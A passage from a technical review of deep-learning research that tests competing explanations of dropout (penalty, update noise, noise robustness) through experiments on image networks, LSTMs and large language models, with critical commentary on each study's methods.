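Another way to test whether dropout acts as input noise is to combine the two. If they did the same job, adding image noise to a network with well-tuned dropout should help little. The evidence from this test is thin. Akbiyik (2019), in *Data Augmentation in Training CNNs*, cites a 2017 paper by Koziarski and Cyganek, which concluded that using noise alongside weight decay and dropout does not improve accuracy. Akbiyik objected that they had not disclosed the settings behind this conclusion, and ran a new comparison.

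Akbiyik trained an 18-layer image network on two subsets of ImageNet, each with about 12,500 to 12,900 training images. One subset had ten easy categories and the other had ten dog breeds. Akbiyik tested every combination of dropout (at a rate of 0.5 or none) and image noise (present or absent), with five runs each. The noise was chosen at random from speckle (which grows with a pixel's brightness), salt-and-pepper noise and blacked-out squares. Image noise had a much larger effect on the dog breeds than on the easy categories, and Akbiyik concluded that image noise can be used alongside dropout.

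The test set mixed clean images with slightly noisy copies of them. A network trained with noise will do better on the noisy copies, so the accuracy figures do not show whether the combination helps on clean images, which is the point in dispute. Akbiyik also says that speckle noise amounts to Gaussian dropout on the input layer. On that view, the experiment compares dropout in two places, and it is less surprising that the two can work together.

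In more recent results, ordinary pixel noise has little effect on the clean accuracy of modern image networks. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* tested training with one noisy epoch after every five clean ones, across three network designs. Compared with the same training without noise, the error on clean images changed by less than one percentage point in every comparison, and most of the changes were improvements. Dropout in one hidden layer had cut the ImageNet error by six points in 2012. The two gains are not directly comparable, since the recent ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights and probably had less overfitting left to remove.

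The experiments also varied how strongly the noisy epochs change the weights. In the scaled version, the size of each noisy step depends on the size of recent clean steps. The table shows results for CIFAR-100 with Gaussian noise. The last column averages over many kinds of image damage, such as blur and bad weather, but excludes added noise.

| Training | Clean error (%) | Error on damaged images (%) |
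|---|---|---|
| No noise | 25.7 | 47.1 |
| Noisy epochs, scaled steps | 24.9 | 43.2 |
| Noisy epochs, unscaled steps | 27.6 | 41.8 |

The network with unscaled steps withstood damage best but did worst on clean images. Its robustness extended beyond the noise it was trained on, since the last column covers other kinds of damage. If dropout's benefit is learned robustness to noise, that robustness must also help on ordinary new data, and with pixel noise it did so only up to a point.

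## Experiments that separate the penalty from the noise in the updates

Dropout boosting and the altered inputs each changed the averaged loss and the update noise together, so those experiments cannot show which of the two makes a network more accurate. Wei and colleagues varied only the update noise. They used language models, which are networks that predict the next word of a text. Dropout makes a very large difference to these models.

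### Averaging several masks per step

In ordinary dropout, each training example passes through the network once per step, under one random mask. Wei and colleagues passed each example through k times under independent masks, averaged the k losses and took one step on the result. This keeps the expected loss, and therefore the dropout penalty, the same, but divides the variance of the dropout noise in the updates by k.

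In the toy example with activations 1 and 2, the gradient for the first unit's weight is 12, −4, 0 or 0, depending on the mask, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 6. Averaging over k = 4 masks keeps the mean at 2 but reduces the standard deviation to 3, and k = 32 reduces it to about 1. If dropout helped only through the averaged loss, a larger k should do no harm, and might help a little because each step would follow the gradient of that loss more closely.

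Wei and colleagues trained LSTMs with a drop rate of 0.4 on the Penn Treebank, which has almost 900,000 words, and WikiText-2, which has about 2.1 million. LSTMs are recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time and keep a running memory of it. The researchers measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average cross-entropy per word. A model with a perplexity of 100 is on average as uncertain as one that chooses between 100 equally likely words, so lower is better. The table gives the best perplexity on held-out text during training.

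| Training | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 122.16 | 144.12 |
| Dropout, 32 masks per step | 89.12 | 98.10 |
| Dropout, 8 masks per step | 83.82 | 95.91 |
| Dropout, 1 mask per step | 73.76 | 90.97 |

The results got worse as k grew. Measured in cross-entropy, the 32-mask networks kept about 63% of dropout's improvement on the Penn Treebank and 84% on WikiText-2. Most of the gain therefore remains when most of the update noise is removed, but a good part of it disappears. If only the averaged loss mattered, all three dropout settings would do equally well. The difference between them is evidence against claim 2, that dropout helps by training the network to answer correctly under the noise, at least as a full explanation.

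To check that the noise was responsible, Wei and colleagues added it back. At each step they drew two more masks and subtracted the gradient under one from the gradient under the other. This difference averages to zero and has twice the variance of dropout's update noise. Multiplying it by √(½(1 − 1/k)) and adding it to the k-mask gradient restores the variance of ordinary dropout. In the toy example with k = 4, the four masks contribute a variance of 9 and the added noise contributes 27, for a total of 36, or 6². In the experiments with k = 4, this brought the perplexity back to the level of ordinary dropout on both texts.

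A weakness of the experiment is that Wei and colleagues used the default settings of an existing code base, which clips any gradient longer than 0.35 to that length. A noisier gradient is usually longer, so clipping shortens its useful part more. Changing k may therefore change the effective step size as well as the noise, and adding the noise back would undo both changes. Tuning the learning rate or drop rate separately for each k might have narrowed the gaps.

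### Expanding the loss around a hidden layer

Wei and colleagues also derived an explicit formula for the penalty. Because earlier exact formulas covered only simple models, the group used Bishop's type of approximation, but around a hidden layer instead of the input.

Let hⱼ be the activations of one hidden layer, and let G(h) be the loss as a function of them. Masking and dividing by p changes hⱼ to hⱼ + δⱼ, where δⱼ averages zero and has variance (1 − p)/p × hⱼ². A Taylor series gives

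G(h + δ) ≈ G(h) + Σⱼ δⱼ × (slope of G in hⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ δⱼδₖ × (second derivative of G in hⱼ and hₖ).

Averaging over the masks removes the middle term. In the last term, only the products of a unit with itself remain, because the mask entries are independent. So

dropout penalty ≈ ½ × (1 − p)/p × Σⱼ hⱼ² × (second derivative of G in hⱼ).

The paper prints the variance factor as q/(q − 1), where q is the drop rate, but this would make the variance negative. The correct factor is q/(1 − q), or (1 − p)/p, where p = 1 − q is the keep rate.

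The second derivative of G has two parts. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the hidden units, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The first part is the diagonal entry of JᵀHJ for unit j. The second part multiplies the first derivatives of the loss by the second derivatives of the outputs, and corresponds to Bishop's curvature term. Wei and colleagues left it out because it can be negative, which makes it a poor regulariser. When several layers have masks, their penalties add up because the masks are independent.

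In the toy example the loss is a squared error, so H is 2. Both slopes are 1, and the formula gives ½ × 1 × (1² + 2²) × 2 = 5, which is the exact penalty. For cross-entropy, H depends on the predicted probabilities. If sₐ is the probability of word a and Jₐⱼ the slope of its total with respect to unit j, then

(JᵀHJ)ⱼⱼ = Σₐ sₐJₐⱼ² − (Σₐ sₐJₐⱼ)².

This is the variance of the unit's slopes across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its probability. A unit that raises every word's total equally has no penalty, because softmax ignores such a shift. If two words each have a probability of 0.5 and the unit's slopes for them are 1 and −1, the variance is 1. If the unit affects only a word with a probability of 0.0001, with a slope of 1, the variance is about 0.0001. The penalty is therefore concentrated on words with probabilities well away from 0 and 1, much like the factor s(1 − s) that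 Wager and colleagues found for logistic regression.

Dropout's noise is not small, but Wei and colleagues argued that much of it can cancel when the next layer adds up many masked activations. In their test on an LSTM with half of the hidden units dropped, the masks raised the training loss by 0.053 on average. Their formula for this penalty accounted for all but 0.009 of the increase, or more than 80%.

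### Training with the penalty instead of the masks

Even a good approximation of the penalty may not be able to replace dropout in training. Wei and colleagues tested this by training LSTMs without masks and adding the penalty to the loss. Calculating the penalty exactly would take too long with thousands of output words, so for each prediction they drew one word from the network's own probabilities and used the squared slopes of the loss for that word. Averaged over the drawn words, this estimate equals the exact penalty.

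Wei and colleagues also approximated the update noise. The middle term of the Taylor series averages to zero, so it adds nothing to the penalty, but its gradient with respect to the weights changes with every mask. They added this gradient to each training step. With dropout using eight masks per step, this gave a perplexity of 74.49 on the Penn Treebank and 90.87 on WikiText-2, close to ordinary dropout on both.

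The next table gives results for the Penn Treebank, where ordinary dropout reached 73.76.

| Penalty | Alone | With the approximate update noise |
|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty (weight decay), tuned | 112.04 | – |
| Hessian replaced by the identity, tuned | 108.76 | – |
| Squared slopes of the actual loss, tuned | 84.06 | 79.54 |
| Full penalty | 84.52 | 72.99 |

The full penalty alone gives about 73% of dropout's improvement in cross-entropy, and adding the noise matches dropout. Wei and colleagues did not tune the penalty's strength. On WikiText-2, the penalty alone reached a perplexity of 92.26, close to dropout's 90.97, and the penalty plus noise reached 84.57, clearly better than dropout.

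Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix leaves the plain sensitivity penalty, which sums the squared slopes of all the outputs. Bishop's result and the 2020 analysis of Gaussian noise gave this form for squared error, but in these experiments it was hardly better than weight decay. In the two-word example, the identity gives a penalty of 2 for the two plausible words and 1 for the very unlikely one, so much of the penalty goes towards steadying predictions that hardly affect the loss. This is a serious problem for the simplest form of claim 3, that dropout amounts to a fixed penalty on sensitivity. The improvement came from stability in the predictions that matter to the loss, measured at the hidden layers and on the training data.

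The penalty based on squared gradients of the actual loss is similar, but uses the true next word instead of a sampled one. It matched the full penalty without the noise, but fell short of the full penalty when the noise was added, even after tuning. So the effects of the penalty and the noise do not simply add up, and a penalty that works well alone may be a poor substitute for the full one when the noise is present.

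It is less clear that the penalty equals dropout's averaged loss. If it did, it should do about as well as dropout with very many masks, but it did better than dropout with 32 masks on both texts. Wei and colleagues take this as confirmation that the penalty captures dropout's effect on the loss. But they left the factor ½ × (1 − p)/p out of their final formula and then set the strength to 2/3. At a drop rate of 0.4, (1 − p)/p alone is 2/3, so the penalty was twice as strong as their derivation implies. That could explain the difference, as could the missing curvature part. Noise from drawing only one word probably does not explain it on the Penn Treebank, where drawing eight changed the perplexity only from 84.52 to 84.27.

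Training with the penalty took about three times as long per step as training with dropout, and training with the penalty and noise together took seven to eight times as long. The replacement is therefore useful for explaining dropout rather than as a practical substitute for it. It supports a modified claim 3, that dropout in these models is close to a data-dependent penalty on the hidden layers plus a particular kind of noise in the updates.

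Why the noise helps remains open. Wei and colleagues point to a heuristic argument that noisy training drifts towards weights at which the noise is small. The size of their approximate noise depends on the activations and on the slopes of the loss, so such a drift would also favour stable networks. Shalova and colleagues proved that a similar drift occurs for small drop rates after the network fits its data. Wei and colleagues did not test whether the same happens in language models. If it does, update noise would be a second source of robustness, and the evidence against claim 2 would be weaker than it looks.

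### Larger data sets and image networks

The benefit of the update noise disappeared when Wei and colleagues used a much larger text, WikiText-103, which has about 103 million words. They trained Transformer-XL, a transformer that keeps earlier text in memory, with a drop rate of 0.1.

| Training | Perplexity, full text | Perplexity, one fifth of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 29.45 | – |
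| Dropout, 1 mask per step | 23.39 | 46.05 |
| Dropout, 2 masks per step | 23.13 | 46.07 |
| Dropout, 4 masks per step | 23.14 | 47.40 |
| Penalty alone | 24.12 | – |

On the full text, four masks did slightly better than one, and the penalty alone gave about 87% of dropout's improvement in cross-entropy. A recurrent network, QRNN, showed the same pattern, with 34.24 for one mask and 32.74 for four. These results support Claim 2 much better, since lowering the averaged loss more accurately did not hurt performance.

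Wei and colleagues concluded that the size of the data set decides whether the update noise matters. The run on one fifth of the text supports this only weakly, because the loss from using four masks was about 3% and two masks made no difference. The drop rate is another possible explanation. At 0.1 the variance factor (1 − p)/p is 0.11, against 0.67 at the 0.4 used for the smaller texts, so there was much less dropout noise to remove.

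Results on image networks mostly match the result on the large text. *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error* (2021) repeated the averaging test with dropout on the last layer of an image network, at a drop rate of 0.4. Averaging over masks did not noticeably change test accuracy, which suggests that dropout's benefit there came mainly from the change in the average gradient. *Multi-Sample Dropout for Accelerated Training and Better Generalization* (2019) reports that using eight masks per step instead of one sped up training and gave lower error, averaged over five runs per setting, on every data set tested. One of these data sets was CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images, so data size alone cannot explain the contrast with the LSTMs.

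Gaussian noise gives the clearest case of harm. *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examines the update noise caused by adding Gaussian noise to a network's activations. The gradient for a weight multiplies a noisy activation by a noisy error signal, and the product of two noisy numbers takes extreme values more often than either number does. The update noise is therefore heavy-tailed and lopsided even though the injected noise is neither. When the injected noise is proportional to the activation, as dropout's is, the bound on the tails gets heavier with depth.

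They then ran their own version of the add-back test on a network that learned a sum of sine waves. Averaging 16 noise draws per step gave a lower training loss than using one draw. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the 16-draw gradients reproduced the worse result of ordinary noisy training, but adding Gaussian noise fitted to the same gradients did less harm, so the shape of the noise mattered as well as its size. On held-out house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, convolutional networks trained with the sensitivity penalty alone consistently did better than those trained with the noise itself.

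These experiments used additive noise with a variance of 0.1 for the held-out comparison, so they provide little evidence about the exact effect of dropout masks. They do show that update noise from injected disturbances is not always good for a network. Together, the averaging tests suggest that the penalty helps in a wide range of settings, while the update noise helps in some and hurts in others. The update noise helped most on small language data sets that the unregularised network badly overfitted.

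### Masks in one direction only

Another way to separate dropout's effects is to apply the masks in only one of the two passes of a training step. In the forward pass the network computes its output, and in the backward pass it sends the error back through the layers to find the gradient. Standard dropout uses the same mask in both.

*Demystifying Dropout* (Gao, Pei and Huang, 2019) defines forward dropout, which masks activations only in the forward pass, and backward dropout, which leaves the output unmasked but masks the activations and error signals used to compute the gradient. It compares both with standard dropout on CIFAR-10, using two networks and six drop rates from 0.005 to 0.3. ConvNet-Quick has three convolutional and two fully connected layers. ResNet-20 is a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. The table gives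 the best mean accuracy over four runs, with the drop rate that achieved it.

| Training | ConvNet-Quick | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 0.7579 | 0.9143 |
| Forward only | 0.7627 (0.05) | 0.9171 (0.05) |
| Backward only | 0.7599 (0.005) | 0.9147 (0.01) |
| Standard | 0.7657 (0.1) | 0.9193 (0.1) |

Gao and colleagues concluded that both the forward and backward passes are necessary to dropout's success. The methods rank in the same order on both networks, but the gaps are very small. On ResNet-20, standard dropout classified 50 more of the 10,000 test photographs correctly than no dropout, and backward dropout classified four more. Gao and colleagues gave no spread across runs, and each dropout figure is the best of six settings, which favours dropout over the single plain run. The results at higher drop rates are more convincing. At a rate of 0.2 on ConvNet-Quick, forward dropout's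 accuracy fell to 0.7211, well below the plain network's, whereas standard dropout reached 0.7617.

Comparing forward dropout with backward dropout does not separate the penalty from the update noise, because the penalty comes from one mask changing both the output and the weights' gradients. In the toy example, forward dropout gives errors of 3, −1, 1 and −3 under the four masks. Each weight's gradient is the error times its full activation, so the gradients average to zero and there is no penalty. Backward dropout starts from the full network's error, which is already zero. At least in this simple case, both remove the penalty, so it is not surprising that neither matches standard dropout. In a deeper network, forward masks can still shift the average gradient, because the layers above are not linear.

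Gao and colleagues then used different drop rates in the forward and backward passes. They added to standard dropout by masking a tiny extra share of units in the backward pass, usually one or two in 10,000. This did better than standard dropout alone in all 20 comparisons they report for three networks, but often by just a few test images. They tuned the extra rate on the ConvNet, which may explain some of the consistency.

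A recent theorem shows that the backward pass has a larger role in very large networks. Maass and Chizat (2026), in *Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets*, compared dropout with the thinned gradients that Chizat and colleagues had studied in networks with one hidden layer. Thinning masks only the finished gradient, which makes it even milder than backward dropout. In a residual network with L blocks of M units, each unit's correction has a weight of 1/(LM), and the effects of independent masks on so many small corrections mostly cancel. With a fixed drop rate, the distance between the two training runs shrinks roughly like 1/L + 1/√(LM).

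In this limit, the penalty and the noise in the output both vanish. A network trained with thinned gradients never computes its output with units missing, so any benefit cannot come from learning to withstand the masks. That would count against claim 2, but the theorem compares two training procedures and does not show that either one improves accuracy. Its constants grow with the length of training, and its smoothness assumption excludes standard blocks with two layers of weights, although Maass and Chizat expect the proof to extend to them. ResNet-20 is far from the limit, and backward masks recovered almost none of the small gain on it.

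### Deterministic penalties in place of dropout

If most of dropout's benefit comes from a penalty, one could remove the randomness and keep most of it. For networks with one hidden layer, Chizat and colleagues proved that dropout becomes equivalent to plain gradient descent on the loss plus the penalty as the width grows, in the regime where the penalty does not vanish. In practice, the results depend heavily on which penalty is used.

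Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, looked for the penalty in trained networks. If a network has settled where the gradient of its ordinary loss is not zero, something else must be cancelling that gradient. They fitted a candidate penalty so that its gradient cancelled the loss gradient as closely as possible, and used this to estimate the L2 effect of dropout in deep networks. They warned that a close fit does not prove that training with the penalty would give the same network. To test this, they propose removing dropout and retraining with the fitted penalty instead. The poor results of weight decay on the language data are a good reason to insist on this test.

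In *Explicit Dropout* (April 2026), Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis trained transformers with penalties instead of dropout masks. A transformer's attention layer uses three weight matrices to compute a query, a key and a value for each token, such as a word or an image patch. It compares each token's query with all the keys and uses the resulting scores to take a weighted average of the values. A small feed-forward network follows. For each of these parts, they derived a penalty on how much a mask would change the result. They tuned the penalty's strength and the learning rate on validation data, and ran each setting with five random seeds.

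The table compares the best random dropout method with the best of their penalties on each task, at a drop rate of 0.2. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds. THUMOS14 tests how well a model detects actions in videos, scored by mean average precision. Its features come from networks pretrained on one of two video collections. GTZAN is a set of music clips sorted by genre.

| Task | Best random dropout (%) | Best deterministic penalty (%) |
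|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.45 ± 0.41 | 86.38 ± 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.11 ± 1.23 | 56.81 ± 2.84 |
| THUMOS14, Kinetics features | 64.58 ± 0.33 | 64.68 ± 0.36 |
| THUMOS14, ActivityNet features | 55.87 ± 0.61 | 56.51 ± 0.37 |
| GTZAN | 85.00 ± 0.86 | 85.78 ± 0.65 |

The penalties were slightly ahead on four of the five tasks and behind on CIFAR-100. Most of the gaps are no larger than the spread, and the results in the right-hand column were chosen from five variants, while those in the left-hand column were chosen from three. It is fair to say that the penalties match random dropout on every task except CIFAR-100, where the penalty's mean is lower and its results vary more.

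Agrawal and colleagues also tried the exact penalty that Arora and colleagues derived for networks with one hidden layer. Applied to the feed-forward part alone, it gave 86.02 ± 0.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 55.42 ± 1.37% on CIFAR-100. When they also applied it to the queries, keys or values, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 47% and 61%, so being exact for one hidden layer did not make it effective inside attention.

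The new penalties are not dropout's exact penalty either. They depend on how often a mask removes two units together, which is the drop rate squared for two different units but the drop rate for a unit paired with itself. The printed formula uses the square in both cases, so the penalty for a value or feed-forward layer reduces to a constant times the squared size of the layer's output. In the toy network, contributions of 1 and 2 get the same penalty as contributions of 100 and −97, because both pairs add up to 3. At a drop rate of 0.5, the correct average would be 3.5 for the first pair and about 4,855 for the second, before the constant factor.

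If the code follows the printed formula, these penalties keep the outputs small without encouraging robustness to the loss of units. Their accuracy then shows that a deterministic regulariser can do about as well as dropout on some tasks, but not that dropout is equivalent to that regulariser. The experiments also omit a baseline with neither dropout nor a penalty, so they do not show how much regularisation these tasks needed.

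## Observations of trained networks and of dropout in large models

The experiments so far changed one part of dropout and measured the effect on accuracy. Researchers have also compared the internals of networks trained with and without dropout. A property that appears together with better accuracy may not be its cause, though, and more than one account of dropout often predicts the same property.

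### Features and sparsity

Srivastava and colleagues trained two autoencoders on MNIST, each with one hidden layer of 256 rectified linear units, and used dropout with p = 0.5 in the hidden layer of one. Without dropout, individual units did not seem to detect anything meaningful. With dropout, they appeared to detect edges, strokes and spots in different parts of the image. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that dropout breaks up co-adaptation, and that this is probably the main reason it lowers error on new data.

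The co-adaptation account predicts cleaner features because each unit must be useful even when others are missing. The noise-robustness account also predicts them, and Vincent and colleagues got edge detectors by adding noise only to the inputs, without dropping any hidden units. The comparison of the two autoencoders also does not link the features to accuracy, since their reconstruction errors on test images were similar. In restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of network that models the probability of its inputs, dropout instead produced coarser features, while the standard machine learned sharp strokes.

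Dropout also made the autoencoder's hidden layer sparser. The average activation fell from about 2.0 to about 0.7, and many more activations were close to zero. It is harder to say which account predicts this. For squared error and a linear output, the dropout penalty adds up the squared contributions of the units to the output. Halving a unit's activations and doubling its outgoing weights leaves that sum unchanged, so the penalty does not explain the lower average. For a fixed total, the penalty also favours many small contributions over a few large ones, which is the opposite of sparsity. But it discourages large contributions that cancel each other, and removing those could bring many activations close to zero. Bouthillier and colleagues also got sparser layers from Gaussian noise on the pixels, so sparsity does not seem to require dropping units.

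### Which units are active for which input

A rectified linear unit outputs zero for many inputs even without dropout, so each input activates its own set of units. In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, a separate group, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014), recorded this set as a string of ones and zeros called a submask. A submask looks like a dropout mask but depends on the input rather than on chance. To find out how much information submasks carry, they classified each test digit by the labels of the examples with the most similar submasks. For a network trained without dropout, this gave 158 errors on the 10,000 MNIST test digits, compared with 161 for the network's own output.

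They then trained networks with three hidden layers of 800 units from five random starts, without dropout, until the error on held-out validation digits stopped falling. They trained again from the same starts with dropout, and paused when the validation error matched that of the networks trained without it. At that point, the submasks of both sets of networks classified digits about equally well. As dropout training continued, the validation error fell further and the submasks improved too.

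Srivastava, Masci and colleagues suggested that dropout either prevents co-adaptation or makes subnetworks more robust by adding noise to their organisation. Their result fits both interpretations. It counts against the idea that dropout improves a network's organisation in ways its accuracy does not reflect, because they saw no difference at equal accuracy. Better submasks may just be another sign of lower error.

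### Weights that point in few directions

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, started from a formula and then looked for its effects in trained networks. They considered squared error, a single linear output and masks on the last hidden layer, where the averaged loss is the ordinary loss plus the exact dropout penalty. They then added a correction for the learning rate. Gradient descent moves in jumps, so it departs slightly from the smooth path that follows the slope continuously. On the loss ½θ² with a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes θ from 1 to 0.9, while the smooth path reaches 0.905. Adding ¼ × learning rate × (squared gradient) to the loss brings the smooth path to 0.9003. Zhang and Xu applied this correction under each mask and averaged over the masks, which gives

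ordinary loss + dropout penalty + ¼ × learning rate × (average squared length of the masked gradient).

They call both added terms implicit regularisation, whereas Wei and colleagues use that name only for the effect of the update noise. The last term would penalise weights at which the gradient varies a lot between masks. But the averaging step does not quite hold when every step draws a new mask. For example, if the loss is 0 under half of the masks and θ² under the other half, the average weight is multiplied by exactly 1 − learning rate at each step, as it is without noise, but the formula gives faster shrinkage.

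This problem does not affect the dropout penalty, which turned out to matter more. Zhang and Xu trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on the first 1,000 MNIST images. Plain training gave 79% test accuracy. Dropout and plain training with the penalty both gave over 88%, and their results were similar at each drop rate. Adding only the learning-rate term to plain training improved accuracy just slightly. This is good evidence for the penalty version of claim 3 in a small network with one masked layer.

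The penalty also affects the directions of the weights. Suppose two hidden units together must output 1 on one training example and 2 on another. If one unit supplies 1 and 0 and the other supplies 0 and 2, the squared contributions sum to 5. If each supplies 0.5 and 1, they sum to 2.5. The penalty is therefore lowest when both units respond in the same proportions. For active rectified linear units, this means that their incoming weights point in the same direction, which Zhang and Xu call condensation.

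They trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on data with a single input, from starting weights that ordinary training hardly changes. With dropout at p = 0.9, the incoming weights condensed into a few directions and the fitted curve oscillated much less. Random batches of two examples did not have this effect, so not every kind of training noise causes condensation. Switching a network that already fitted the data to either dropout or the penalty also led it to a condensed solution. In another test, networks with 1,000 hidden units learned from data generated by a network with two hidden units and six free parameters. Those trained with dropout did well on new data once they had more than six training examples, while those trained without it did badly.

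The noise-robustness account predicts condensation, because several units that do the same thing protect the network when one is missing. The idea that dropout makes units do different things predicts the opposite. Copies need not be a drawback, because they make a wide network equivalent to a narrow one, and a simpler network may overfit less. Condensation is compatible with the reduced correlations between hidden units in Mori and Mignacco's model, where the units share a direction but have different errors. Zhang and Xu's proof covers only networks with one input and one hidden layer that fit the data exactly, but they also found fewer distinct directions in an 18-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10.

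### Flat minima

A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Many researchers associate flat minima with better results on new data. Zhang and Xu moved the weights of trained networks in random directions and found that the loss rose more slowly in those trained with dropout in all four cases they tested.

| Network and data | Accuracy without dropout (%) | Accuracy with dropout (%) |
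|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network on MNIST | 98.1 | 98.7 |
| VGG-9 on 2,048 images from CIFAR-10 | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 | 34.1 | 54.7 |
| Transformer on 2,048 translated sentences | 34.7 | 49.3 |

The large gains in the last two rows are partly due to weak baselines. On CIFAR-100, Srivastava and colleagues reached about 56.5% accuracy without dropout in 2014, higher than the dropout result here.

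The noise-robustness account directly predicts some flatness, because switching off a hidden unit has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero. A network that withstands the masks therefore also withstands certain large changes to its weights. The penalty account also predicts flatness. Zhang and Xu proved that once a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units fits its data exactly, following the penalty lowers the total curvature of the loss.

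It is less clear that flatness improves accuracy. Dauphin and colleagues tested a gradient penalty, a common way to look for flat minima, and found that it helped some networks and harmed others. Zhang and Xu's penalty produced condensation, flatness and better accuracy together, so their experiments cannot show which of the first two, if either, caused the improvement.

### Dropout that lowers the training loss

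These observations all concern networks that would otherwise overfit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, instead studied networks too small to fit their training data well. They trained ViT-T, a small image transformer, on the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs for 600 passes, and in one version used dropout only for the first 50.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Final training loss |
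|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 76.3 | 3.033 |
| Dropout throughout, drop rate 0.1 | 71.5 | 3.437 |
| Dropout for the first 50 passes | 76.7 | 2.991 |

The gain in accuracy is small, but the average standard deviation across seeds was only about 0.14 points, and early dropout lowered the training loss in every small network tested. A pure penalty account does not easily explain the lower loss, because the weights that minimise the loss plus a penalty cannot have a lower loss than the weights that minimise the loss alone. The penalty was also absent for the last 550 passes, so both networks finished training on the same objective. The early penalty could still have moved the weights to a region from which later training reached a better solution, but the benefit would then depend on the path of training, which a formula for the averaged loss does not describe. Claim 2, that dropout helps by training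 the network to answer correctly under the noise, has a similar problem, because the network did not have to withstand masks during those 550 passes.

Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that early dropout helps by counteracting the randomness of the batches. With dropout, the gradients were smaller, yet the weights moved further from their starting point. During roughly the first 1,000 steps, the gradients from different batches pointed in more similar directions and were closer to the gradient of the full network on the whole training set. After that, dropout made them less accurate. The early improvement is surprising because dropout's random masks add noise of their own, but two results support the explanation. Early dropout stopped helping with batches of 8,192 images, where each gradient is already close to that of the whole training set. It also didn't help the larger ViT-B, which overfits.

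In networks that do overfit, starting dropout late can work better. Liu, Xu and colleagues trained ViT-B with stochastic depth, a form of dropout that skips whole blocks of layers. Test accuracy was 77.0% without it, 81.6% with it throughout, and 82.3% when it started after the first 50 passes through the data. But early dropout worked better in a simple fully connected network that also overfit. *Dropout Universality* (2026) trained this network 50 times on 20,020 speech clips, and dropout in the early steps gave a test loss 0.136 ± 0.007 lower than uniform dropout did. Most of the test speakers also appeared in the training data, so the test was easier than one with new speakers.

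### Language models with little or plenty of text

Developers often train large language models on each piece of text only once, which leaves little opportunity to memorise it. Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, compared this approach with many passes over a small sample. They trained T5, a transformer that learns to fill in missing pieces of text, and measured how accurately it did so on new text.

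| Training text | No dropout (%) | Dropout (%) |
|---|---|---|
| About 34 billion tokens, once | 64.5 | 63.6 |
| About 134 million tokens, 256 times | 61.7 | 62.9 |

Dropout recovered 1.2 of the 2.8 points lost by repeating a small sample, but it reduced performance by 0.9 points when text was plentiful. Every account that treats dropout as a remedy for overfitting predicts the gain. The penalty account also explains the loss, at least by analogy with linear regression, where the dropout penalty does not fade as data accumulate. Srivastava and colleagues had described a similar "sweet spot" on MNIST, where dropout did not help with too little data and made little difference with a lot. Larger models needed more dropout, and Xue and colleagues found that the best drop rate for the largest T5 model, with 2.8 billion weights, was 0.2 or 0.3.

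In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) confirmed that dropout harms models that see their text once. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, and two Pythia models, which predict the next word and have up to 1.4 billion weights. The models without dropout had the lowest loss on new text and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Higher drop rates did more harm. Dropout in only the first 35% of training was also worse than none, unlike in the image networks. One possible reason is that an image network trains on each photograph hundreds more times after dropout ends, while a single-pass language model never trains again on the text it saw with dropout.

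They also tried to change facts stored in the BERT models. MEND, which edits the weights, succeeded more often in models trained without dropout, while a method that edits the activations worked equally well in models trained with and without it. They suggest that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit misses some of them. This agrees with the idea that redundancy protects against dropout masks, but they did not look for the copies directly.

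### Large models in 2026

Unit dropout has largely disappeared from the initial training of large language models, according to Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*. Xue and colleagues list GPT-3 among the large models trained without dropout, but Elhoushi and colleagues state that it kept the settings of the original transformer. Both agree that no dropout is reported for the newer LLaMA models. Xue and colleagues name Galactica as the exception that did use dropout. It is a science model with 120 billion weights that made four passes through its training text. Dropout remains more common in fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller data set. PaLM's developers used it only there, and Liu, Bauer and Manning used it for fine-tuning even in models they had first trained without it.

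Elhoushi and colleagues argue for bringing back stochastic depth, which they call layer dropout. They ran more than 2,400 training runs, with models from 271 million to 8.2 billion weights. The best schedule skipped later layers more often and reduced the skipping to zero by the end of training. For a model with 906 million weights, this saved 5% of the computation and gave a loss on new text of 1.951, against 1.953 without dropout. At 10% savings the loss was 1.955. The benefit is mainly that training takes less computation, or reaches a lower loss with the same amount.

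These models also tolerate missing layers after training. Without layer dropout, the loss rose sharply if the model stopped even one layer early, but models trained with it barely changed when they left out a portion of the last layers. Part of this robustness remained even when dropout was gradually reduced to zero by the end of training. However, when Elhoushi and colleagues skipped each layer 20% of the time throughout training, the full model's loss on new text rose from 1.953 to 2.008. So a network can learn to tolerate its masks and still do worse on new data. This is evidence against claim 2 as a general rule, but it doesn't count against the claim for networks that overfit, because these models saw their text only once.

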